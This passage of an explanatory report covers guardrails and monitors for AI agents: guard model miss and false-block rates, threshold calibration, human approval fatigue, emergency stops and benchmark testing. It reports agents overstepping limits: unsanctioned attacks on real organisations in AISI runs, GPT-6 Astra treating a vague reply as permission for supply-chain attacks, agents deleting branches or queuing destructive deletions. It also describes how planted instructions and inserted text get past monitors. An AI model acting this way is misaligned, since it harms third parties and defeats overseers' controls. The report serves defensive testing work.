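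In driving simulations, the monitor's longest warning came 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that gave no false alarms, and 38.66 seconds before at stricter thresholds. With household agents, asking the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behavior by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Halting the agent cut unsafe behavior by 94%, but it completed fewer tasks. The quality of the predictions depends on which facts the expert chose and how closely later runs resemble the recorded ones. An agent following a stranger's hidden instructions may well behave differently from the recorded agents.

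### Blocking on a cautious estimate of harm

ProbGuard relies on one learned model of how events unfold, and that model could be wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that keeps many theories of the world and acts on the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. If the guardrail averaged the theories instead, a majority of wrong ones could outweigh the right one.

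Let *P*(*i* | *Z*) be the probability of theory *i* after the observations *Z*. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. If *I*(α) is the set of plausible theories, the guardrail blocks action *a* when

max over *i* in *I*(α) of *P*(harm | *Z*, *i*, *a*) > *C*,

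where *C* is the highest acceptable probability of harm.

For example, suppose the email assistant proposes to pay a supplier's invoice and the guardrail has three theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's invoices are sound | 60% | 1% |
| The supplier makes clerical errors | 30% | 4% |
| Someone has taken over the supplier's email | 10% | 60% |

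The average chance of harm is 7.8%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the payment if it used the average. With α at 0.05, the third theory needs a probability of at least 5% to count as plausible. It has 10%, so the cautious estimate is 60% and the guardrail blocks the payment. With α at 0.2, the third theory no longer counts as plausible, so the estimate falls to 4% and the guardrail allows the payment.

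Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ × *P*(*i*\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious estimate never falls below the true probability of harm for any action. Here *P*(*i*\*) is the probability the guardrail initially assigned to the true theory. The proof works because evidence seldom counts heavily against the theory that produced it. The chance that the true theory's probability ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Otherwise, its probability stays above α, so the theory always counts as plausible.

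The theorem doesn't require the observations to be independent, but it has other demanding assumptions. The true theory has to be on the guardrail's list from the start, with a probability above zero, and the developer needs to know how low that probability might be to choose α. The guardrail also has to calculate the probabilities exactly, and it needs data that carry information about harm, which the paper leaves for others to collect. If the agent could tamper with the records of harm, the observations would start to favour a theory that predicts the records over one that predicts the actual harm.

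Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too large. There were 1,024 possible patterns of payouts, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Even in this small world, the guardrail rejected almost every lever when α was that low, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it usually underestimated the danger of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding. In between, it did about as well as averaging the theories. A real guardrail would also need a neural network to approximate the probabilities, and the paper leaves open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit that network's errors.

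### The curve of misses and false blocks

Whatever the number measures, the gate compares it with a threshold, and moving the threshold trades misses for false blocks. Suppose a guard model can detect only whether an email to an unlisted recipient contains an account number, and whether it names a person:

| Content of the email | Share of rule-breaking emails | Share of permitted emails | Ratio |
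|---|---|---|---|
| An account number | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| A named person but no number | 30% | 19% | 1.6 |
| Neither | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

The best policy blocks the emails with the highest ratio first, because the ratio is the number of percentage points of rule-breaking emails the gate stops for each percentage point of permitted emails it blocks. These are the results:

| Emails the gate blocks | Miss rate | False-block rate |
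|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Those with an account number | 40% | 1% |
| Also half of those with a named person, at random | 25% | 10.5% |
| All of those with a named person or an account number | 10% | 20% |
| Also half of the rest, at random | 5% | 60% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

These points form a curve on a graph, and no rule that uses the same information can do better than the curve. Any other rule would let through some emails from a group with a high ratio and block some from a group with a lower one. Blocking the high-ratio emails instead would stop more rule-breaking emails with the same number of false blocks. A second threshold or a vote among several programs doesn't help, because emails that look identical to the gate must have the same chance of being blocked. The statisticians Neyman and Pearson proved the general result, and Ray applies it to gates on agents.

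The information available to a guard model limits how well it can judge, and an actual model may fall well short of that limit. When Ray averaged the scores of three models that had read the same text, the average performed slightly better than the best of the three, presumably because together they made better use of the text. But a gate that receives only a score cannot recover what the model overlooked.

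Even a good judge can reach a very low miss rate only by blocking many permitted actions. Ray simulated a judge whose scores average 0 for permitted actions and 2.5 for violations, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. When this judge misses 10% of violations, it wrongly blocks 11% of permitted actions. Cutting misses to 1% raises false blocks to 43%, and cutting misses to 0.1% raises false blocks to 72%.

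### A test of 23 guard models

Ray measured such curves for 23 models, including general-purpose and dedicated guard models. All scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals an attacker might plant.

The usual summary of a curve is the area under it, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted item, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of .5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The 23 models' AUCs ranged from .660 to .858. Ray compared the others with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google with an AUC of .813, and found none demonstrably better after correcting for the number of comparisons. Larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones. With only 35 violations, though, the test would usually have missed any difference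 smaller than about .1, so it doesn't show that the models are equally good.

These items were short instructions, not full tool calls. The models did not receive the agent's earlier actions, its tool results or any indication of who wrote the instruction. Many planted goals are harmful only because a stranger wrote them, and a request to send a payment looks the same whether it comes from the user or a stranger. Most of the models Ray tried did much better on 60 hand-labelled tool calls, and one small model reached an AUC of .98. The AgentDojo figures are therefore evidence of how well the models judge instructions alone, and a poor guide to how they would judge actions in context.

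### Setting the threshold from known violations

A developer who wants to keep the miss rate below a target can use conformal calibration. The guard model first scores *n* known violations. For a target miss rate τ, the developer calculates *k* = (*n* + 1)τ, rounded down, and sets the threshold at the *k*th lowest score. With 99 violations and a target of 5%, *k* is 5, so the gate blocks any action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest violation.

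The method works because a new violation of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The gate misses it only if it ranks among the lowest *k* of the *n* + 1 violations, which has a probability of at most *k*/(*n* + 1), and this is no more than τ. This holds for any guard model, provided that new violations resemble the known ones. The bound applies to the miss rate averaged over possible sets of calibration examples, so an unlucky set can produce a higher rate. The method also does not limit false blocks, since a gate that blocks every action would meet any target for missed violations.

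In Ray's study, the method often blocked everything. Ray repeatedly split the items in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. Each half had only 17 or 18 violations, so at a 5% target *k* came to less than 1 and rounded down to zero. That left no score to use as a threshold, so the method blocked everything for all 23 models.

At a 10% target, *k* was 1, so the threshold was the score of the most innocent-looking violation in the half. Gemma-2-9B, the model with the most detailed published results, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted items, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 90%. At a 20% target, its measured miss rate was 13.8%, but the uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, so the data could not confirm that it met the target.

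More examples would help with the rounding. With a 5% target, the threshold blocks everything unless there are at least 19 known violations, and a few hundred would keep one odd case from determining the threshold. Long episodes need far more under Ray's simplest method, which divides the acceptable risk among the actions. A 1% risk over 1,000 actions means a target of 0.001% for each, which requires at least 99,999 known violations. Ray shows that this division is unnecessary if the developer has complete episodes to calibrate on.

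### What developers report from use

Much now depends on these models. Claude Code can run scheduled tasks with nobody present. The guard model then normally allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for a person, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says Codex's reviewer should block attempts to send private data to untrusted destinations, which is very close to the email assistant's rule.

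| Guard model | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping | 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by staff |
| Claude Code, August 2026, after changes | 7% of synthetic attacks | Not reported |
| Codex, April 2026 | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overstepping | At most 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Claude Code, outside test | 81% of 142 dangerous actions | 19.8% of 111 harmless actions |

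The table can't be used to rank the products, because each developer chose its own test cases. The false-block rate also depends on what counts as an action. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 Codex actions needed to leave the sandbox and the reviewer denied 7, which is about 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. The miss rate likewise depends on which attacks are included. The reviewer missed 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack, and 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering. They say that most of the extra misses were not serious.

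The August figure for Claude Code comes from work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo attacked the guard model, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo attacked again, including with cases it had not shared with Anthropic. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The main change was to give the guard model more information, such as whether a code repository is public or private, which can reduce misses without blocking more legitimate actions. But lowering the threshold for blocking would also have reduced misses. Without a false-block rate from the same tests, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from blocking more legitimate actions.

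The outside test gave a much worse result. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the testers wrote 128 scenarios around four routine maintenance jobs, varying how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Of the 253 resulting actions, 93 never reached the guard model because Claude Code allows some kinds of action, such as edits inside the project folder, without its approval. The guard model missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among the 160 it did check. Some actions may be mislabelled, because another Claude model labelled them, though people checked its work.

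The scenarios were also harder than everyday work, but they test a weakness Anthropic acknowledges. In most of the misses it examined, the guard model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks for a tidy-up has not necessarily agreed to lose earlier work permanently. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the guard model's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

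Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, distrusts AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are non-deterministic, and prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections. Trębacz and colleagues also say they don't expect AI reviewers to provide deterministic guarantees. Randomness is probably a smaller problem than error, since a developer can set a guard model to choose its most probable answer each time, as Ray did, but the model will then repeat its mistakes fairly consistently. Willison's preference still makes sense where a sandbox can prevent the harm, because its limits don't depend on a judgment that might be wrong. But a sandbox that lets the assistant reach its mail provider can't identify which emails disclose an illness.

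### When guard models share blind spots

Inserted text can mislead guard models, and in Ray's tests it measurably raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 models. Adding a second model improves protection only if it catches cases the first one misses.

Shared training is a plausible cause of such overlap. Many models learn from similar public text, and some guard models start from the same base model as the agent they judge. If that base model has learned that "clean up" implies permission to delete, the agent may propose a deletion and the guard model may approve it for the same reason.

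Limited evidence suggests that this happens. In Ray's study, models from seven companies agreed with one another more than with the correct labels. The models may share blind spots, or the labels may have depended on who wrote each instruction, which the models did not know. Ray also tested a pair of models on 34 selected items. Inserted text got past the more resistant model on 45% of them and past both models together on 41%, so the second model added very little. The sample is small, and Ray does not generalise from it.

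One remedy is to give the layers different information. Ray built 123 pairs of cases in which the tool call and wording were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted material in the other. A judge that reads only the action can do no better than chance on these pairs. When the source was included, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score 97% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 56% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 50% for one with half a billion. The additional information helped only models capable of using it, which may also be why Anthropic's guard model got worse when it was given more to read.

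Claude Code's two checks are designed to use different information. One scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other judges the agent's actions without reading that material, so text that gets past the first check never reaches the second. A check can also use the agent's written reasoning or, as *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) proposes, its internal states. Anthropic points out that checking actions can catch an agent that hides its reasons, and checking reasoning can catch one whose actions look harmless.

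The other remedy is to use different models, which should help most when they come from different developers and were trained on different data. In Ray's small comparison, averaging two models from different companies raised the AUC from .814 to .828, and adding a third raised it to .839. These gains are small enough that they could be due to chance, and all three models received the same text.

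## What happens after an action is blocked

Suppose the email assistant has already paid the plumber $700 today and proposes another $400, which would exceed the $1,000 cap. If the gate blocks the payment, the bill is still unpaid and the assistant is still trying to pay it, so the gate's designer also has to decide what happens next.

| Response | What happens to the $400 payment | When it is suitable |
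|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The gate blocks it without giving a reason | The reason would help an attacker |
| Explain | The gate blocks it and tells the assistant that $300 remains for today | The assistant can find a way to comply, such as paying the rest tomorrow |
| Substitute | The gate sends $300 instead | The user has agreed to part payments in advance |
| Ask a person | The gate holds it until the user decides | Waiting does little harm, and the user may want to make an exception |
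| Stop the system | The gate blocks it, and the assistant loses all its access | The assistant keeps trying, or someone seems to have hijacked it |
| Undo | It goes out by mistake, and the user asks for the money back | The gate has missed a violation whose effect is reversible |

Claude Code combines several of these. When its guard model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands control to a person, or shuts the agent down if nobody is there. Anthropic argues that this design makes false blocks tolerable, because each usually leads to only one retry. The limits also restrict how many attempts a hijacked agent gets.

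### Why a test on recorded actions can mislead

Replaying recorded runs and counting the calls a gate would block is an easy way to test the gate, but recordings made without it don't show what the agent would do after reading a refusal. Ray proves that collecting more recordings cannot solve this. Two systems can produce identical recordings and identical guard-model scores, yet after a block one ends the task safely and the other proposes a new violation.

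The actions a gate has blocked can also help predict whether a later one will break a rule. In a small worked example, Ray considers an agent that makes a second proposal if the gate blocks its first. The second proposal always gets the same score, but it breaks a rule 60% of the time if the first looked dangerous and 2% of the time if the first looked harmless. To limit the chance of a breach to 5%, a gate that keeps a record of the first proposal has to block an average of 0.55 permitted actions per episode, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

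Ray also ran a small agent live on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, for 949 episodes in each of three conditions:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Strict (guard model with 3 billion parameters) | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Lighter (guard model with 7 billion parameters) | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks, but blocking 78% of calls at random would also have stopped many, so the result is weak evidence that the gate can tell attacks from legitimate calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's effect on attacks could be due to chance. A good score on recorded material did not guarantee good results. No other model demonstrably beat Gemma-2-9B in Ray's comparison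 of 23 guard models. Yet in the banking tasks, at a setting that blocked 35% of calls, it reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes with and without the strict gate, matched by task and attack. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 of them and only with it in 5. Ray attributes those 5 to the gate blocking one action and so diverting the agent into another attack. That is plausible, but some of the 5 may be due to chance, since the totals changed when Ray reran the same episodes. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 38 without a gate and rose from 4 to 9 with the strict gate. The strict gate clearly helped overall, but it is less clear how often blocking caused an attack.

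### Steering the agent back to a safe course

When a car is speeding toward an obstacle, refusing to act can cause a crash. Pandya and colleagues therefore built ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with one that leads back to safety. It uses ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines such as aircraft within safe limits.

Let ℓ(*s*) be the margin of safety in state *s*, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a negative value meaning failure. If *z* is what the agent knows and π is a way of choosing actions from now on, the value of the agent's situation is

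*V*(*z*) = max over π of min over *t* of ℓ(*s*ₜ).

*V* is the smallest safety margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible. If *V* is negative, failure is already unavoidable. ReGuard estimates the same quantity for each proposed action. If the result is positive, the action goes ahead; otherwise, a recovery policy chooses a different one.

A shopping task shows why the guardrail has to look ahead. A cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout. A Llama model from Meta, acting without the guardrail, first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The third removal lowered the total but made the budget impossible to meet, because the agent could remove only two of the four items left, and the two cheapest cost $50.99 together. It finished at $118.98, while ReGuard finished at $40.94.

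ReGuard stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts, and the Llama model did so for five. GPT-4o also managed seven without special training, so this test provides little evidence about the method. In the driving simulation, which is better evidence, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. The best of five general-purpose models given the same text descriptions did so in 39.5%, and a version of the guardrail given the car's exact position did so in 85.2%.

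Pandya's team also tried a guard model that could only stop the car. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, which cannot happen with a real car. Adding a recovery policy barely improved the success rate, because the guard model checked only whether the next step would cause a crash and so intervened too late. ReGuard's monitor and recovery policy are trained together, so the monitor can intervene while recovery is still possible. However, the monitor is overconfident and detected only 56% of the actions from which the recovery policy would fail.

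The method needs a simulator that reproduces the consequences of actions, and it learns one fixed definition of failure. The simulator and the definition are easier to provide for a car on a simple track than for an assistant that deals with banks and plumbers. A payment gate can use a simpler substitute action if someone has checked it in advance. Ray shows that such substitutes can save some of the work that blocking loses. A $300 payment, for example, obeys the cap but leaves $100 unpaid, and the plumber might charge a late fee on that.

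### How people handle approval requests

Ray's theory treats a person who reviews blocked actions like a safe substitution only if that person never approves a violation. Data from 2026 on coding agents show that real users fall far short of this standard. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. Its study of paid testers provides better evidence. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

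Many users also avoid permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These self-reports probably understate the problem. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, only three read requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to get rid of them.

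Approval requests are often uninformative. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

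### How much time and information a decision needs

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured the effect of better requests. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

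Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
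| The same facts, linked to the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from providing more information. Linking the same facts to the consequence may have helped further, but the data are also compatible with no gain. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the last two screens did equally well, with 7 of 30 approved on each. Every other request the volunteers saw was unsafe, which probably kept them more alert than Anthropic's testers, who saw only one unsafe request in a whole session.

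If a user spends 33 seconds on each permission request, 100 requests would take 55 minutes. Few users will spend that long, so developers need to make their agents ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's claim that running commands in a sandbox cuts Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. People may also judge larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they review, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though someone who rejects a plan may just want the work done differently.

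Standing rules can also reduce requests, but only if they allow or block an action without asking the user. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared users' own rules with approval of every action and with review by a model. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results from 113 people, users' own rules blocked the least overreach. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", and then approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

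It is better to let the gate decide the cases it can and leave the uncertain ones to a person. Hossain and colleagues tested a gate that tracks which files an agent used to make other files. It cut the share of attacks that took effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent without asking anyone. But when the gate's records were incomplete, blocking every uncertain action reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain's team suggests sending those cases to a person with a note of what is missing from the records.

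### Whether the approver only absorbs the blame

An approval request also creates a record that a particular person agreed to an action. If that person had no realistic chance of noticing the danger, the record shifts the blame to them without preventing any harm. In the auditor example, a user who saw only the file name and the recipient would appear to have authorised the leak, although the agent assembled the file and the developer chose what the screen showed.

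The evidence supports this criticism of particular designs more than of human approval in general. Even with the short description, Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, and with the most informative screen they refused about three-quarters. Approvers can be a real safeguard if they have the relevant facts, enough time and the authority to refuse without being penalised for the delay. An organisation can test its approvers by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its study, and counting how many people refuse it. If almost everyone approves it, the organisation has no good reason to hold the approver responsible when a truly dangerous request gets through. Laws that require human oversight face the same difficulty.

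### Stopping the system

An emergency stop has to work even if the agent tries to continue, so a message telling it to stop is not enough. To stop the email assistant, the user's software should revoke its credentials at the bank and the mail provider, end the program and every copy of it, and cancel any payments it has scheduled. Scheduled actions are easy to forget. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The guard model flagged the commands before they ran, but if it hadn't, ending the agent's session might not have cancelled the queued deletions.

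Someone also needs the authority to use the stop and a clear rule for when to use it, because staff under pressure may decide to carry on, as OpenAI's did after the alert in June. Claude Code's limits of three and 20 blocks are an automatic version of such a rule. A developer can rehearse a stop on a test system by triggering it mid-task and counting the actions that still take effect.

Stopping a task halfway can itself cause damage. The assistant may repeat an unfinished payment after a restart unless the gate's log is preserved through the stop. A vehicle needs a safe state to move into, such as being parked at the roadside.

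### Undoing what the system has done

Undoing an action requires preparation before the agent starts. It takes a copy of the earlier state, stored where the agent can't change or delete it, and a record of what the agent has done since. Someone also has to test that the copy can be restored.

Version control, which keeps earlier versions of a project's files, already gives programmers much of this. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without consulting the guard model, partly because users can review the changes in version control. But version control restores only what the programmer has saved to it, so Claude Code now gives the guard model the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests also state whether an action is reversible, so that people know where to focus their attention.

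Many effects outside the agent's own files cannot be undone. The user can replace a leaked password, but cannot take back a diagnosis emailed to a stranger. A refund is a new payment that requires the recipient's cooperation, which an attacker won't give. When an action would have a permanent effect, delaying it can give the user a chance to cancel. For example, if the payment software holds each transfer for ten minutes and sends an alert, the user can cancel the transfer if someone sees the alert in time.

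## Testing how well a guardrail holds

The ten-minute delay on transfers protects the email assistant's user only if it works when something goes wrong. The same is true of every other control on the assistant, so the developer has to test them, in roughly this order:

1. Write down the policy and the error rates to aim for. For emails that disclose personal data, the developer might accept a miss rate of 1% and a false-block rate of 2%.
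2. Run the agent without the guardrail, with a mock bank and mail server, and count how often it breaks the rules.
3. Give the guardrail tool calls from ordinary work and count the permitted ones it blocks.
4. Give it a fixed set of known attacks and count the misses. The set stays the same, so that the developer can compare one version of the guardrail with the next.
5. Let an adaptive attacker, preferably someone from outside the company, try to defeat the guardrail within a stated budget of time or attempts.
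6. Run the agent on the same tasks with and without the gate, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next.
7. Repeat the tests whenever the model, the tools or the rules change.

If the developer used known violations to set the guardrail's threshold, as in conformal calibration, the tests need to use different violations. Otherwise the guardrail's score partly reflects how well the threshold fits the examples used to set it.

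### How often an unguarded agent breaks the rules

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published two results in 2026 on what agents do without their usual safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in July, in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the cyber classifiers, the developers' filters against hacking.

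In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

These counts are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but, according to OpenAI, did not explain what the agents could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. The runs also affected one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

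In September, AISI reported the results of a simulation in which it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, again with the classifiers off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

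Clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to complete the attack. It succeeded in 26 of 50 runs under the earlier instructions and in 4 of 49 after AISI told it that anything not listed was out of scope, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

Both of AISI's results measure the need for a guardrail, but the filters that might have stopped these actions were off, so the tests don't show how often those filters would miss. If a guardrail missed 10% of Astra's attacks, about 3% of the simulated runs would still end in an attack, and if it missed half, about 15% would. Measuring the actual miss rate requires a test with the guardrail switched on.

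The need also varies with the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that combined very hard hacking problems with a tempting target in the surrounding test software. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did, the opposite of AISI's ranking. OpenAI also simulated 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a check for serious misbehavior flagged Astra 34 times (about once in 1,600 tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (about once in 740). A developer whose assistant pays plumbers therefore has to measure the rate of misbehavior on tasks like the assistant's own, rather than use a rate from a hacking test.

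### What the benchmarks measure and leave out

Developers often start with a benchmark, a ready-made set of tasks and attacks. The version of AgentDojo that Ray used pairs 97 ordinary tasks with 35 planted goals in 949 combinations. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a version with 629 combinations, so two AgentDojo scores may not be comparable.

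After each attack, a program inspects the simulated world to decide whether the attack succeeded, for example by checking whether money moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also checks whether an agent can achieve the attacker's goal when its own user asks for it. Without this check, an incompetent agent would look secure. In Ray's live tests, the agent completed only a quarter of its tasks even with no gate, so some attacks probably failed because the agent could not carry them out.

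AgentDojo has no malicious users. AgentHarm tests how agents respond to such users by requesting multi-step tasks such as fraud and harassment, and measures whether the agent refuses or goes ahead. Neither benchmark is designed to measure how often an agent oversteps while trying to help an honest user, as the coding agent did when it deleted branches on a shared server.

The 2026 benchmark AgentDyn has longer tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Some include helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard*, so a guardrail that rejects everything third parties write will fail legitimate tasks. CaMeL, the design that keeps its planning model from seeing untrusted text, let no attacks succeed on AgentDyn but completed no tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), which cites this result, explains that CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each part of the benchmark.

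*AutoDojo*, a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, sorts the 60 tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark by how much the user's request leaves open. Only 18 requests are fully specified. The other 42 leave the agent to work out the action or some detail of it, which makes it harder for a gate to check that action against the request.

No public benchmark tests a particular user's limits, such as a $1,000 cap or a list of approved correspondents, so the developer has to write those tests, including cases just inside and just outside each limit.

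### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a guardrail goes through *n* independent trials without a failure. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of test series would have no failures.

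| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A developer who runs 300 trials without a failure can claim a failure rate below 1%, but claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. With one failure in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*. A developer who sees one failure in 300 trials can therefore claim only a rate below 1.6%, and would have needed about 475 trials with no more than one failure to claim a rate below 1%.

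The claim being tested determines what counts as a trial. If 300 complete runs of a guarded agent end without a breach, the agent and guardrail together probably fail in fewer than 1% of runs. But the agent may never have tried to break a rule. To show that the guardrail itself probably misses fewer than 1% of violations, the developer needs 300 rule-breaking actions, and the guardrail has to catch all of them. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra did something seriously wrong about once in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, collecting 300 such actions would take roughly 480,000 tasks. Developers therefore write violations themselves or provoke the agent into committing them, and the resulting miss rate applies to violations of that kind.

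The trials also have to be independent. The 949 AgentDojo attacks share 35 goals, and a gate that misses a goal in one task may well miss it in many others. If a gate stopped all 949 attacks, counting them as independent trials would put its failure rate below 0.32%. But if the outcome depended entirely on the goal, the test would amount to only 35 trials, and the bound would be about 8%.

### Attackers who learn from failure

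The formula does not apply to an adaptive attacker, whose attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Suppose that one in 10,000 wordings of an email gets past the guard model. A tester who tries 300 wordings at random has only a 3% chance of finding one that works, and will probably report a failure rate below 1%. That figure is correct for random wordings, but an attacker can learn from each refusal and, after finding a wording that works, use it every time.

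Even among fixed attacks, the failure rate depends heavily on how they are written. In InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, planted instructions hijacked an agent based on GPT-4 in 24% of cases, and in 47% after the testers strengthened the instructions.

Results against an adaptive attacker should state what the attacker knew and how many attempts it had. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model designed to run on users' own devices, does this for AgentDojo. The attacker is another model, Claude Opus 4.6, which refines each attack for up to six rounds, stopping if it succeeds. The report also gives the share of user tasks that the agent still completes. When OpenAI tests whether Astra can be talked into giving harmful help, it counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

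A test that gives an attacker several attempts isn't necessarily adaptive. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran 1,810 prompt injections from competitions held earlier in 2026 against Astra. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but nobody had adapted those attacks to Astra.

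The success rate with more attempts is also hard to predict. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% in 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 45% of the time. If instead attacks always succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios and never succeeded in the rest, the success rate after 100 attempts would still be 8.5%.

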